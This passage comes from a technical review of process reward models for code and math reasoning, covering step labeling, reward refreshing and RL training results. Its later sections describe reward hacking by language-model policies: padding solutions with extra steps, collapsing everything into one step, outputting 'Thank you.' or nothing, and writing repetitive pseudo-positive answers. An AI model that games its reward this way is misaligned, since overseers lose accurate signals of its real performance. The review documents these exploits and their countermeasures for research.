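The PRM never beat the ORM when all lines were included, but it led by 0.6 to 1.0 points, or three to five problems, when only the last three were. The programs average seven lines, so scoring the last three mostly means scoring nearly complete programs, which is close to what an ORM does.

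Li, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *CodePRM*, label steps in the plan instead of steps in the program. Each step is a thought in ordinary language, such as "sort the intervals by start time". A tree search expands each thought into several programs, and the thought's label is the average share of hidden tests that those programs pass. If three programs pass 100%, 80% and 60% of the tests, the label is 0.8. A thought whose programs all pass 90% of the tests gets 0.9, whereas a pass-or-fail rule would give it 0.

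The model also reads a finished program and its results on the public tests before it scores the thoughts. When Li and colleagues trained a PRM as is usually done for mathematics, with binary labels and no execution results, it chose programs no better than random scores did. They suggest that thoughts about code are too abstract to judge alone, whereas steps in mathematics often contain a partial result.

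When CodePRM selected one of 16 GPT-4o-mini programs for each problem in the APPS benchmark, the selected programs solved 54% of introductory problems, 52% of interview problems and 23% of competition problems. Programs selected by the released Math-Shepherd model solved 37%, 37% and 21%, but unlike CodePRM, that model doesn't receive the results of running the programs on tests. The main experiments don't include an outcome reward model (ORM) with the same inputs as CodePRM, so much of the gain could come from the test results instead of the step scores.

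A more informative comparison is with RethinkMCTS, a search method that also revises its thoughts using execution results. Li and colleagues' method, which uses CodePRM to choose the thoughts to revise, solved one to eight more problems per hundred than RethinkMCTS in each of 12 comparisons. Revising more thoughts did not reliably help, possibly because the policy sometimes replaced a correct thought with a wrong one.

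In *Reasoning Through Execution*, Yu, Gu and colleagues (2025) question whether code needs a trained PRM. Their method, outcome-refining process supervision (ORPS), searches over alternative strategies, runs the resulting programs and measures how they perform. The language model then critiques its own reasoning using those measurements, and the critique helps to score each branch. Yu and colleagues report 26.9% higher correctness and 42.2% better code efficiency across five models and three benchmarks. Those figures measure the whole search procedure, so they don't show how much scoring intermediate reasoning improves on using test results alone.

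In a separate analysis, *Reasoning Through Execution* found that scores computed after running a complete program worked better than scores for individual lines, and that trained reward models did worse than the untrained method. According to the paper, line-level scores do worse because they are based on an incomplete thought and little information.

### Line scores as training rewards

If every program fails its tests, a policy that learns only from test results can't tell which attempt came closest. Dai and colleagues used a PRM to supply that information. They sampled programs from four stages of an ordinary PPO run and located the first error by binary search, using 20 completions at each step of the search. They labeled lines before the error +1, later lines −1, and comments 0.

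A program still receives a reward of 1 for passing all tests. Its average line score is added with a weight of 0.25 if the program fails and 0.025 if it passes. Line scores lie between −1 and 1, so a failing program receives at most 0.25 and a passing one at least 0.975. The PRM can therefore rank failing programs without giving any of them a higher reward than a passing one.

Dai and colleagues also used the PRM as the starting point for PPO's value network, a sensible choice because the PRM's labels estimate value. The table compares both uses with PPO trained on test results alone, showing the percentage of problems solved. HumanEval has 164 handwritten problems, and this version of LiveCodeBench has 612 tasks collected between May 2023 and July 2024.

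| Policy | Use of the PRM | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 73.8 | 62.4 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Value network | 75.4 | 63.1 | 29.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Line rewards | 76.0 | 63.4 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Both | 74.3 | 65.4 | 30.1 |
| Doubao-Lite | None | 65.1 | 61.9 | 28.2 |
| Doubao-Lite | Value network | 69.8 | 63.3 | 28.2 |
| Doubao-Lite | Line rewards | 70.0 | 62.1 | 28.9 |
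| Doubao-Lite | Both | 70.9 | 63.8 | 29.8 |

Using the PRM both ways beat the baseline in all six comparisons, by 0.5 to 5.8 points. It hardly affected results on the hardest LiveCodeBench tasks, where Qwen2.5-7B went from 1.4% to 1.7% and Doubao-Lite from 1.7% to 1.6%. It helped on responses of more than 100 tokens, but had a neutral or slightly negative effect on shorter ones.

The gains also depended on discarding most kinds of training example. When Dai and colleagues trained the PRM on all their labels, Doubao-Lite solved 26.9% of LiveCodeBench, less than the 28.2% it solved without a PRM. The 29.8% in the table came from training only on programs that failed but had a prefix the completer could still finish correctly. The discarded programs either passed or had no prefix the completer could finish correctly, so they contain no transition from good lines to bad ones.

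Line labels can also come from sources other than rollouts. In *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2025), a teacher model alters or rewrites lines of a program, and the labels come from running the changed program. The paper reports better results than outcome-only training on complex tasks. *BoT-GRPO* (2026) penalizes individual lines of React web applications using compiler messages, a linter (a program that flags suspicious code) and a judge model. Compiler messages are quick to get and precise, but a program can compile and still do the wrong thing.

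### Rewarding the reasoning behind correct programs

Fan and colleagues score the reasoning that precedes a program, and count the score only if the program passes every test. The total reward is

R = format + outcome + (outcome × reasoning score)

where format and outcome are each 0 or 1, and the reasoning score lies between 0 and 1. The score covers the reasoning as a whole, so the method needs no step labels.

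Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct generated the reward model's training data. For each problem, it wrote a line of reasoning, then an improved version and a version with a deliberate flaw, such as a false fact or a logical gap. The reward model learned to prefer the better version in each pair.

This helps most when GRPO would otherwise learn nothing. If four programs all pass, their outcome rewards are equal and every advantage is zero. With reasoning scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the advantages become +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. But because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, scores of 0.53, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.47 would produce the same advantages. The method acts on small differences as strongly as on large ones, and the reward model isn't very good at telling better reasoning from worse. It picked the sounder of two texts in 62.6% of 219 pairs that people had checked, while guessing would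 get 50%.

Scores were still higher than with test results alone. The table shows the percentage of problems Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct solved after each kind of training. BigCodeBench is a harder set of programming tasks, and the average covers all nine test sets and subsets in the study.

| Training | LiveCodeBench, easy | Medium | Hard | BigCodeBench, full | BigCodeBench, hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
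| None | 56.1 | 3.8 | 6.9 | 41.0 | 18.2 | 50.4 |
| GRPO on test results | 58.5 | 15.1 | 9.7 | 52.0 | 29.7 | 54.9 |
| With reasoning score | 68.3 | 20.8 | 9.7 | 54.0 | 33.8 | 58.5 |

Fan and colleagues emphasize a 16.1% relative improvement over the untrained model, but more than half of that comes from ordinary GRPO. The reasoning score adds 3.6 points on average and nothing on the hard LiveCodeBench problems. Adding it for failed programs too gave worse results than the gated reward. In a shorter run, they also compared the method with a graded reward that distinguishes compilation errors, crashes and failed tests. The graded reward reached 24.1% on LiveCodeBench, the reasoning score 25.3% and the two together 27.1%.

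### Fourteen subjects

Law, medicine and history have no tests to run, though exam questions in these subjects often have a known answer. VersaPRM (Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is a PRM trained on all 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, with step labels from a judge. According to Lee and colleagues, training on many subjects significantly improved its answer selection across those subjects. The VersaPRM study tested only PRMs that score steps directly, so it couldn't establish whether step labels were better than outcome labels.

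Lee and colleagues made that comparison using VersaPRM's training data. They trained four reward models from the same base model. One ORM and one PRM score directly, while the other ORM and PRM write a critique first. In mathematics, with human step labels, the direct PRM beat the direct ORM. Both critique-writing models beat the direct ones, with the ORM slightly ahead of the PRM.

Across the 14 subjects, the direct PRM lost its lead and did about as well as the direct ORM. The critique-writing PRM did worse than the other models. The critique-writing ORM did best overall, with no notable weakness in any subject, and also did best on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond. On medical and legal exams, it beat the critique-writing PRM on one policy's solutions and roughly matched it on another's. However, it took 0.057 seconds per solution, over 100 times as long as either direct model.

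When Lee and colleagues trained each model on a single subject, both direct models got much worse, and the ORM declined slightly more. So VersaPRM's benefit from broad training data doesn't seem specific to step labels.

### Why long solutions hurt step scoring

Like labeling errors, scoring errors accumulate over a solution, so a PRM is more likely to reject a sound solution if it is long. Lee and colleagues prove that, under assumptions about the size and correlation of step errors, the expected squared error of a PRM's log score grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while an ORM's stays below a constant. That constant could be high, so the proof doesn't establish which error is larger at a particular length.

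In their data, the PRMs' ability to recognize right answers fell considerably more than the ORMs' did as solutions got longer. Across subjects, the correlation between average solution length and the gain over majority voting was −0.61 for the critique-writing PRM but only −0.06 for the direct one. Filtering had removed many long solutions from the critique-writing PRM's training set, which may explain part of the difference.

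Self-correction is the other problem, because PRMs usually learn that everything after the first error is wrong and so may reject a solution that recovers. Lee and colleagues tested this on the 15.3% of ProcessBench solutions that have a wrong step but a right final answer. The PRMs did particularly badly, and larger base models made them worse while improving the ORMs. The ORMs' performance dropped when the earlier steps came from other solutions, so they weren't simply recognizing memorized answers.

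However, the share matches the 521 solutions on which Zhang and colleagues gave PRMs credit for finding the error. Lee and colleagues count rejecting such a solution as a failure because its answer is right. Some of these solutions later correct the mistake, while others never do. Lee and colleagues' test suits someone who wants right answers, but it penalizes a PRM for rejecting unsound reasoning.

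### Steps that rules can check

In some professional work, written guidelines determine the intermediate steps, so a program can check them without rollouts or a judge. *Beyond Outcome Verification* (Pronesti, Belz and Hou, 2026) applies this approach to risk-of-bias assessment, the part of a medical evidence review where reviewers judge whether a study's design could have distorted its results. A reviewer might check whether a trial assigned patients at random and whether staff could predict the next assignment. The guideline specifies which judgment follows from the answers.

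Pronesti and colleagues reward each reasoning step that satisfies fixed rules. Across several datasets, their method reached up to 6.5% higher F1 than training on checked outcome rewards. F1 here measures the quality of the assessments, not error location. They also report much better agreement between the steps and the final judgment. Fixed rules avoid the noise of sampling completions, and the policy has no neural judge to exploit. But they only work where experts have already turned the reasoning into explicit criteria, which few subjects have.

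### Proofs

The last line of a proof is the statement given in the problem, so there is no unknown final answer to match. Suppose a policy has to prove that the sum of two odd numbers is even, and begins by writing both numbers as 2k + 1. This is a mistake because it covers only the case where the numbers are equal. Yet nearly every rollout will end with "so the sum is even". If a program checked only that conclusion, nearly every rollout would count as a success and every step would get a label of 1.

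A judge could grade the completed proofs instead, but its errors would carry over into the labels. Grading eight completions per step would also take far more work than reading the original proof once. For proofs in ordinary language, it makes more sense to train a verifier that reads the argument itself.

Formal proof languages offer a firmer check because a program accepts a proof only if every inference follows the rules. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) list this kind of acceptance among the rewards that don't require a person to evaluate each solution. They describe scores from learned reward models and judges as proxies, and warn that feedback becomes easier to exploit as it relies less on independent evidence.

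A formal checker makes rollouts possible again because it can test whether each completion is a valid proof. But the checker already establishes whether the existing steps are valid, so rollouts would add an estimate of whether the model can finish from there, which is useful for search. The formal statement must also express the intended theorem, which the checker can't verify.

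## What happens to the labels when the policy changes?

Reinforcement learning changes the policy, but existing step labels stay the same. A rollout label holds only for the completer that produced it, so a step that leaves a difficult integral might get a soft label of 0.2 from a weak model and 0.9 from a strong one. A trained reward model also depends on the solutions in its training data, so it may give a correct step a low score because the new policy writes differently.

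*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) separates these two effects. Let r be the PRM's score for a prefix, q₁ the prefix's value for the completer and q₂ its value for the policy now in use. Then

r − q₂ = (r − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂)

The first bracket is the PRM's error in predicting its own labels, and the second is the difference between the two models. If q₁ is 0.9, q₂ is 0.2 and the PRM's score is 0.85, the total error of 0.65 is the sum of −0.05 and 0.70. More training data from the same completer can reduce only the first part. The paper reports tests of a PRM built on InternVL3-8B, a model that reads images and text. The PRM's scores were too high on average, and the bias was larger on unfamiliar problems.

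After successful reinforcement learning, the second bracket usually has the opposite sign, because the policy now succeeds more often than the old completer did. This would be harmless if every value rose by the same amount, since the ranking of steps would not change. But if training mostly improves the policy's algebra, a step that leads to messy algebra might rise from 0.3 to 0.8 while an alternative rises from 0.5 to 0.6. A PRM trained on the old labels would still score the alternative higher.

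Math-Shepherd gave an early sign of this problem. Peiyi Wang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with PPO, using their PRM's step scores as rewards, and then used the same reward models to choose among 256 solutions. The table shows the percentage of problems solved before and after training.

| Selection method | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after | MATH500, before | MATH500, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
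| Majority vote | 83.9 | 87.4 | 35.1 | 42.3 |
| ORM | 86.2 | 87.6 | 36.4 | 41.3 |
| PRM | 87.1 | 88.4 | 37.3 | 41.1 |
| Vote weighted by PRM | 86.3 | 89.1 | 38.3 | 43.5 |

On MATH500, the PRM went from 2.2 points above majority voting to 1.2 points below it. Peiyi Wang and colleagues think the initial reward model was no longer good enough for the stronger policy. The policy may also have learned to exploit the PRM's mistakes, but that doesn't easily explain why the ORM fell behind too, since the ORM's scores weren't used to train the policy. The final gap is only about six problems, and weighting the votes by the PRM's scores still improved the result.

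### Measuring progress with a different model

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that the model behind the step labels should differ from the policy. They call it the *prover*, and they reward a step for the change it causes in the prover's chance of success. A *process advantage verifier* (PAV) is a network trained to predict this change from rollouts. If π is the policy and μ the prover, the reward for a step is

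Q^π + α · A^μ, where A^μ = Q^μ(after the step) − Q^μ(before the step)

Q is the value of the prefix for the model in the superscript, and α sets the weight of the progress term.

Progress helps when a search compares steps from different prefixes. Suppose one step lowers the chance of success from 0.60 to 0.55, and another raises it from 0.30 to 0.50. A search that ranks steps by value alone keeps the first, even though that step made success less likely. If the prover's values are the same and α is 1, adding progress to value gives rewards of 0.50 and 0.70, so the search keeps the second.

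In reinforcement learning, the algorithm already subtracts a baseline from Q^π to get the advantage A^π. Rewarding the policy's own progress, with the policy as its own prover, would only multiply that advantage by 1 + α.

The prover also can't be too weak or too strong. Setlur and colleagues illustrate this with a "best-of-K" prover, which makes K attempts with the policy and succeeds if any is right. If the policy's value is q, this prover's value is 1 − (1 − q)ᴷ. Suppose the policy's chance of success is 12.5% before a step, 20% after a good step and 5% after a poor one. The table shows the progress different provers would assign, with invented values for the weak model.

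| Prover | Value before the step | Progress from the good step | Progress from the poor step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much weaker model | 0.005 | +0.005 | −0.005 |
| The policy itself | 0.125 | +0.075 | −0.075 |
| Best of 4 | 0.414 | +0.177 | −0.228 |
| Best of 32 | 0.986 | +0.013 | −0.180 |
| Best of 128 | 1.000 | 0.000 | −0.001 |

The weak model nearly always fails and the best-of-128 prover nearly always succeeds, whichever step the policy takes, so neither provides much signal favoring the good step. The best-of-4 prover separates the two steps most clearly.

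Setlur and colleagues' theorem turns this into a condition on two quantities, both calculated over the steps that the policy might take next:

- Distinguishability is the variance of A^μ.
- Alignment is the average of A^μ · A^π.

The guaranteed improvement from one policy update grows with distinguishability and falls if alignment is strongly negative. A good prover therefore distinguishes between the policy's steps without ranking them in the opposite order. It doesn't have to solve problems better than the policy does. When the policy's values are no higher than about 1/K, switching to a best-of-K prover increases the variance by a factor on the order of K², while alignment worsens by at most a factor of K. In the table, going from one attempt to four multiplies the variance by about seven. The proof assumes exact values, a small learning rate and a simplified policy whose choices in each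 state can change independently, so it can help in choosing a prover but doesn't guarantee improvement for a real language model.

### What process advantage verifiers achieved

Setlur and colleagues tested the method on MATH with Gemma 2 models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. They used beam search, which keeps a fixed number of partial solutions, samples three next steps from each and retains the best. With a best-of-4 prover, the search was over 8% more accurate than choosing among complete solutions with an ORM, and 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient. Elsewhere in the paper, they report an efficiency gain of 5 to 10 times.

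That comparison changes both the reward and the search method. Using the PAV only to rank complete solutions gave the 9-billion-parameter policy a gain of about 4% over the ORM, so much of the remaining gain probably comes from searching step by step. Beam search with PAVs was also eight times as compute-efficient as beam search using only the policy's values, which is better evidence that the progress term itself helps.

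The results for different provers fit the theory. For the 2-billion-parameter policy, best of 4 was a better prover than best of 2 or best of 32 at every beam size. When the three Gemma models served as provers for each other, the 9-billion-parameter model was the best prover for the 27-billion-parameter policy.

In reinforcement learning, PAV rewards gave over 7% higher accuracy than outcome rewards alone and reached the same accuracy with about a sixth of the training samples. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked better for both the 2- and 9-billion-parameter policies. Both provers became weaker than the policy within a few updates, yet the fixed PAVs continued to help. A label can apparently remain useful after the policy surpasses the prover used to produce it, as long as it still separates the policy's better steps from its worse ones. Setlur and colleagues expect that updating the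 prover during training would help further, but they couldn't run that experiment.

### Refreshing the reward during training

Other methods try to keep the reward up to date with the policy. PRIME, introduced by Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, retrains the reward model throughout. It uses the implicit reward, which gets step scores from a model trained only on final answers:

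1. The policy writes four solutions to each of 256 problems, and a program checks them against reference answers or tests.
2. PRIME drops problems that were too easy or too hard for the policy.
3. The reward model scores every token of the remaining solutions.
4. The check results serve as training labels to update the reward model.
5. The policy learns from the token scores and the checked outcomes together.

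The update needs no extra solutions or step labels, because outcome training already requires the same solutions and checks.

VinePPO (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2024) computes soft labels directly from rollouts, without training a reward model or a value network. It runs nine new rollouts from the current policy at every step of every training solution, so the labels always describe the policy being trained. Every token in a step gets the same advantage, which is the change in the soft label across that step.

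SAPO, Chen and colleagues' method that tests only two steps per solution, works in rounds. In each round, the policy generates new solutions, its rollouts correct the PRM's predictions of where the first error occurs, and a new PRM starts from a copy of the current policy. The PRM's average step scores then determine which solutions the policy should prefer.

| Method | What it refreshes | Added cost | Measured gain |
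|---|---|---|---|
| PRIME | The reward model, at every training step | 28% more time per step | 41.0% average accuracy on seven test sets, compared with 36.9% for outcome rewards alone |
| VinePPO | The value estimates, at every training step | Up to twice as long per iteration as PPO for a 7B policy, and up to five times for a 1.1B one | Reached PPO's best accuracy in 1.5 times less time (7B) and 3 times less (1.1B) |
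| SAPO | The PRM, once per round | Two rollout tests per labeled solution, plus retraining | GSM8K accuracy rose by 3.6 to 4.8 points between the first and third rounds |

These gains can't be used to rank the methods because they have different baselines. PRIME's gain was measured with RLOO, an algorithm similar to GRPO that compares each solution's reward with the average reward of the others. PRIME added 1.7 points with GRPO and 3.6 with PPO. With RLOO, it reached the same training reward as outcome-only RLOO in 40% of the steps, but in about half the time because each step took longer. Cui and colleagues put the extra time per step at 24%, but their timings of 680 seconds with PRIME and 531 without it imply 28%.

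SAPO's gain includes the effect of more policy training. When Chen and colleagues labeled the PRM's training steps by the final answer alone, third-round accuracy fell by about two points for each of the two models they tested. Ordinary GRPO scored higher than SAPO on GSM8K for Qwen2.5-0.5B (46.2% versus 41.6%) but lower for the other two models.

VinePPO's result shows that frequent updates aren't enough on their own. PPO's value network also trains alongside the policy, but Kazemnejad and colleagues found that it predicted values poorly. For most of the training, it picked the best of five possible next steps about as often as chance. They also compared both methods with reference values computed from 256 rollouts per prefix. VinePPO's estimates, which used nine rollouts each, were within 0.05 of the reference 70% to 90% of the time, while the value network reached 65% at best. Most prefixes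 must have had values close to 0 or 1, because nine rollouts can't produce an estimate within 0.05 of a true value of 0.5 (the nearest are 4/9 and 5/9).

Cui and colleagues compared PRIME and VinePPO by training a 1.1-billion-parameter model on MATH. After 96 training steps, PRIME had reached 18.8% on MATH500 in 1.22 hours and VinePPO 18.4% in 13.94 hours. The accuracy difference is only two problems, but VinePPO took about eleven times as long. The comparison somewhat favors PRIME, because VinePPO is slowest relative to PPO when the policy is small. Even so, VinePPO's new rollouts from every reasoning step brought no visible advantage over PRIME's reward model, which learned from final answers.

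### Frozen and updated rewards compared

Cui and colleagues also tested whether the updates matter by running PRIME with EurusPRM, which they had trained in advance, freezing it in one run and updating it in another. They measured its accuracy by how often it scored a solution with a right answer above one with a wrong answer. The frozen model started with high accuracy but gradually got worse, while the updated one improved. The policy trained with the updated model also did better.

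A third version did best. Its reward model started as a copy of the untrained policy, so at first it gave every token a reward of zero, and learned only from the policy's own solutions. Cui and colleagues suspect that starting both models from the same weights reduces the mismatch between them. The size of the reward model hardly mattered. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, average accuracy was 32.0%, 32.6% and 31.8% for reward models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, respectively.

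This is good evidence for updating the reward model, but it doesn't isolate the effect of unfamiliar solutions. The policy was trained to raise the frozen model's scores, so it could also have exploited that model's errors. Accuracy was also measured on whole solutions, so the updated model may not have become better at finding wrong steps. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) cites research suggesting that implicit rewards may generalize worse than ordinary reward models and rely on superficial features of the wording. The paper instead trains a model to predict the value of each prefix directly.

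Chen and colleagues paired the third-round policy with PRMs from different rounds and measured how often the policy's rollouts contradicted each PRM's labels, using the same set of GSM8K solutions for every pair.

| PRM and policy | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-round PRM, first-round policy | 58.6% | 60.3% | 54.5% |
| First-round PRM, third-round policy | 58.7% | 61.5% | 56.5% |
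| Third-round PRM, third-round policy | 54.6% | 54.5% | 51.4% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the PRM and the policy need to stay synchronized, but most of the improvement from updating the PRM seems to come from having a better PRM, not from matching it to the policy. The old PRM disagreed with the new policy only 0.1 to 2.0 points more often than with its own policy, while replacing it with the third-round PRM reduced disagreement by 4.0 to 7.0 points. On the programming problems of MBPP, the old PRM disagreed slightly less often with the new policy than with its own for two of the three models.

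Other work from 2026 also favors updating the reward model, though less directly. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) alternates between updating the reward model and the policy, and reports better results than training with a reward model fitted in advance. Its rewards are based on simulated human preferences between whole responses, and its gains also depend on a change to the policy update, so the result may not carry over to step rewards. Gadetsky and colleagues trained policies against fixed PRMs, and one run collapsed within 50 iterations as the policy exploited the reward.

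*RLAnything* (2026) trains a policy and a PRM together, both on a mix of outcome and step rewards. As the weight on step rewards increases, the PRM is trained less to predict outcomes and more to agree with its own other verdicts. *RLAnything* proves that this training still improves outcome prediction if those verdicts are better than random guesses. If they aren't, the PRM could reinforce its own mistakes even while staying up to date with the policy, so checked outcomes remain important.

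Freezing a reward model doesn't necessarily save time either. *PRPO* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with scores from the frozen Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which ran on eight H200 GPUs. Scoring made each training step 73% longer than with GRPO alone, compared with a 28% increase for PRIME. The hardware and model sizes differ, but using a large frozen PRM can evidently add more time than updating a PRM the same size as the policy.

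## How do policies exploit step rewards in training, and what prevents it?

Reinforcement learning pushes the policy toward higher step rewards, which it can earn by reasoning better or by writing text that the PRM overrates. Researchers call the second *reward hacking*, and its simplest form is writing more steps.

### Sums, minimums and changes in value

Suppose a padded solution has twelve steps that the PRM scores at 0.8 each, and a concise one has five steps at 0.9. If the reward is the sum of the scores, the padded solution gets 9.6 and the concise one 4.5, so the policy learns to pad. If the reward is the lowest score, the concise solution gets 0.9 and the padded one 0.8. GRPO subtracts the average step score, but padding can still increase the reward, because trivially true steps may score above average.

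*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reports that policies can earn very high rewards by repeating unnecessary steps. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes the same behavior. It uses the PRM to flag circular reasoning and deducts 0.3 points from flagged solutions that never reach the right answer. Such a penalty works only if the PRM recognizes the repetition.

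Rewarding changes in value removes the incentive to pad. Let Φₜ be the estimated chance of success after step t. If each step earns the change in Φ, the total over T steps is

(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + … + (Φ_T − Φ_T₋₁) = Φ_T − Φ₀

If each step's reward is the change in an estimate Φ, the intermediate values cancel when the rewards are summed. If the estimate starts at 0.5 and ends at 0.9, the total is 0.4 whether the solution has five steps or fifty. Setlur and colleagues' progress term has this form, with the prover's values as Φ.

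This is *potential-based shaping*. *Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1999 proof that adding such differences to a reward doesn't change which policies are optimal. For finite solutions, this holds only if the final value, Φ_T, is the same for every solution. If Φ_T is the PRM's score for the finished solution, the policy can still gain by ending with text the PRM scores too highly.

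### PURE

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame summed rewards for much of the reward hacking with PRMs. Their method, PURE, rewards a solution by its worst step. Each step up to the worst one gets the lowest score as its *return*, the total reward from that step onward. Later steps get zero. Standard training code adds rewards, so Cheng and colleagues rescale each score rᵢ before the addition:

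rᵢ* = rᵢ · e^(−rᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(−rⱼ/τ)

The weights add up to 1, so the total is a weighted average of the scores and can't exceed the highest one. A small τ puts nearly all the weight on the lowest score. Training uses τ = 0.1, which gives a total of 0.201 for scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2.

The table shows one of Cheng and colleagues' training examples, a wrong solution whose first three steps only plan the work. Their PRM gives bad steps negative scores. They used τ = 1 for this illustration, so the PURE returns only approximate the minimum.

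| Step | PRM score | Summed return | PURE return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Planning | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2. Planning | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3. Planning | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4. Solving | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5. Solving, first error | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6. Solving | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7. Solving | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8. Solving | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9. Solving | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

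Summed returns make the planning steps more probable and the solving steps less probable, so the policy learns to plan without solving anything. PURE makes all nine steps less probable, especially the one containing the first error.

Cheng and colleagues trained three policies on about 8,000 MATH problems. With summed rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25, even when a tenth of the problems also had checked outcome rewards. By step 80, its average accuracy on five test sets was around 30%, down from 39.5% before training. With PURE, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps and reached the same MATH500 accuracy as training with checked outcome rewards alone in about 30% as many steps. The table gives average accuracy on the five test sets.

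| Policy | Untrained | Checked outcomes only | PURE, step scores only | PURE, with checks on 10% of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

Using the minimum only delayed the hacking. Cheng and colleagues saw hacking in every run without answer checks. At step 270 of one run, the share of correct answers fell sharply while the PRM's rewards kept rising. The table reports the best saved checkpoint, so it doesn't reflect these collapses. Checking answers for about 800 of the 8,000 problems kept training stable and gave the best averages. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, though, most of the five-point lead over training on checked outcomes comes from nine of the 40 problems in AMC23. On the other four test sets, the lead averages 0.6 points.

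Policies can exploit PRMs trained on either human or automatic labels. Cheng and colleagues observed this with a PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels. In *Linking Process to Outcome*, policies rewarded by PRMs trained on Math-Shepherd's automatic labels filled their solutions with repetition, and accuracy fell as rewards rose.

### One long step, no steps and sudden repetition

Cheng and colleagues found two other exploits. One came from a baseline that subtracted the group's average reward per step from every step, which penalized solutions with more steps. If the total reward is 0.8 and the baseline is 0.2 per step, a four-step solution nets 0 and a one-step solution nets 0.6. The policy learned to write everything as one step, which left the PRM no intermediate steps to score. Calculating the baseline per token, using the maximum length rather than the actual length, fixed this.

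In the other exploit, the policy stopped answering and wrote "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. The PRM processes text from left to right, so its score for a harmless first sentence can't reflect that no solution follows. Taking the minimum step score doesn't help when there is only one. *PRPO* similarly reports that a 7-billion-parameter policy trained on step rewards alone eventually produced short, meaningless strings.

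Rewarding checked outcomes doesn't prevent every collapse. Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step rewards in a run that also used checked outcomes. At step 361, some solutions with right answers became long and highly repetitive. The checker still rewarded these solutions, which Cheng and colleagues call *pseudo-positive*, and training had collapsed by step 365. Giving such solutions a reward of 0 hardly helped, because the policy produced kinds of repetition that the researchers' detector missed.

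### Repairs that rely on checked outcomes

Several methods from 2026 keep the step scores but use checked outcomes to limit their influence. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) introduces PROGRS, which adds a process score to each solution's outcome advantage. For wrong solutions, it first subtracts the average process score of the wrong solutions to that problem. In one example, a policy assumed that four variables were equal and wrote a fluent solution with the wrong maximum. The solution's process score was 0.736 and the average for wrong solutions was 0.643, so its bonus shrank to 0.093. PROGRS also lowers a solution's process score if its step scores fluctuate within groups of three steps.

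This centering subtracts a constant only from wrong solutions, so it removes a push toward wrong answers as well as reducing noise. Removing that push explains why accuracy fell so much without centering better than noise reduction does. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues argue that centering reduces noise without changing the expected update, which would be true if they subtracted the same constant from every solution.

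*PRPO* splits each solution where the policy was most uncertain about the next token and standardizes the PRM's score for each segment. It then adds the solution's outcome reward, minus the group average, to every token. A high-scoring segment can still earn a positive reward when the solution is wrong. For example, a segment with a score of 0.9 has a standardized value of +1.38. If the solution is wrong and half the group is right, the outcome term is −0.5, so the segment still gets +0.88. The method is also sensitive to where it splits the text, and splitting solutions into equal parts instead reduced accuracy on MATH500 from 64.4% to 29.8%.

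*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the PRM only to locate the first error in wrong solutions. Tokens before the error get a reward of 0.5, later tokens get 0, and every token of a correct solution gets 1. Suppose one solution in four is correct and the first error comes 40% of the way through each wrong one. The average reward is then 0.4, so the advantages are +0.6 for tokens in the correct solution, +0.1 for tokens before an error, and −0.4 for the rest.

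Even with this reward, the policy padded its solutions by splitting large steps into small ones, which put more text before the detected error. Liu and colleagues countered this by withholding the reward from the last stretch of the correct part, equal in length to the problem statement.

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses step scores only when every sampled solution to a problem is wrong, which would otherwise give GRPO nothing to learn from. This is common on hard problems. Before training, it happened on 45.6% of MATH problems for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy and 41.7% for the 7-billion-parameter one. In those groups of solutions, each step's reward is the sum of its own score and all later ones, normalized across the group. Agrawal and colleagues prove that shifting or rescaling all the sums together doesn't change the rewards. But padding one solution changes only that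 solution's sums, so the proof doesn't rule out the twelve-step exploit.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved with each method, with outcome rewards alone, and with a simpler use of step scores. For PROGRS, the outcome-only baseline is DAPO, a variant of GRPO.

| Method | Policy and test | Outcome rewards alone | Simpler use of step scores | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROGRS | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH500 | 68.4 | 67.8 (no centering) | 74.9 |
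| *PRPO* | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH500 | 61.2 | 64.0 (average score added to outcome) | 64.4 |
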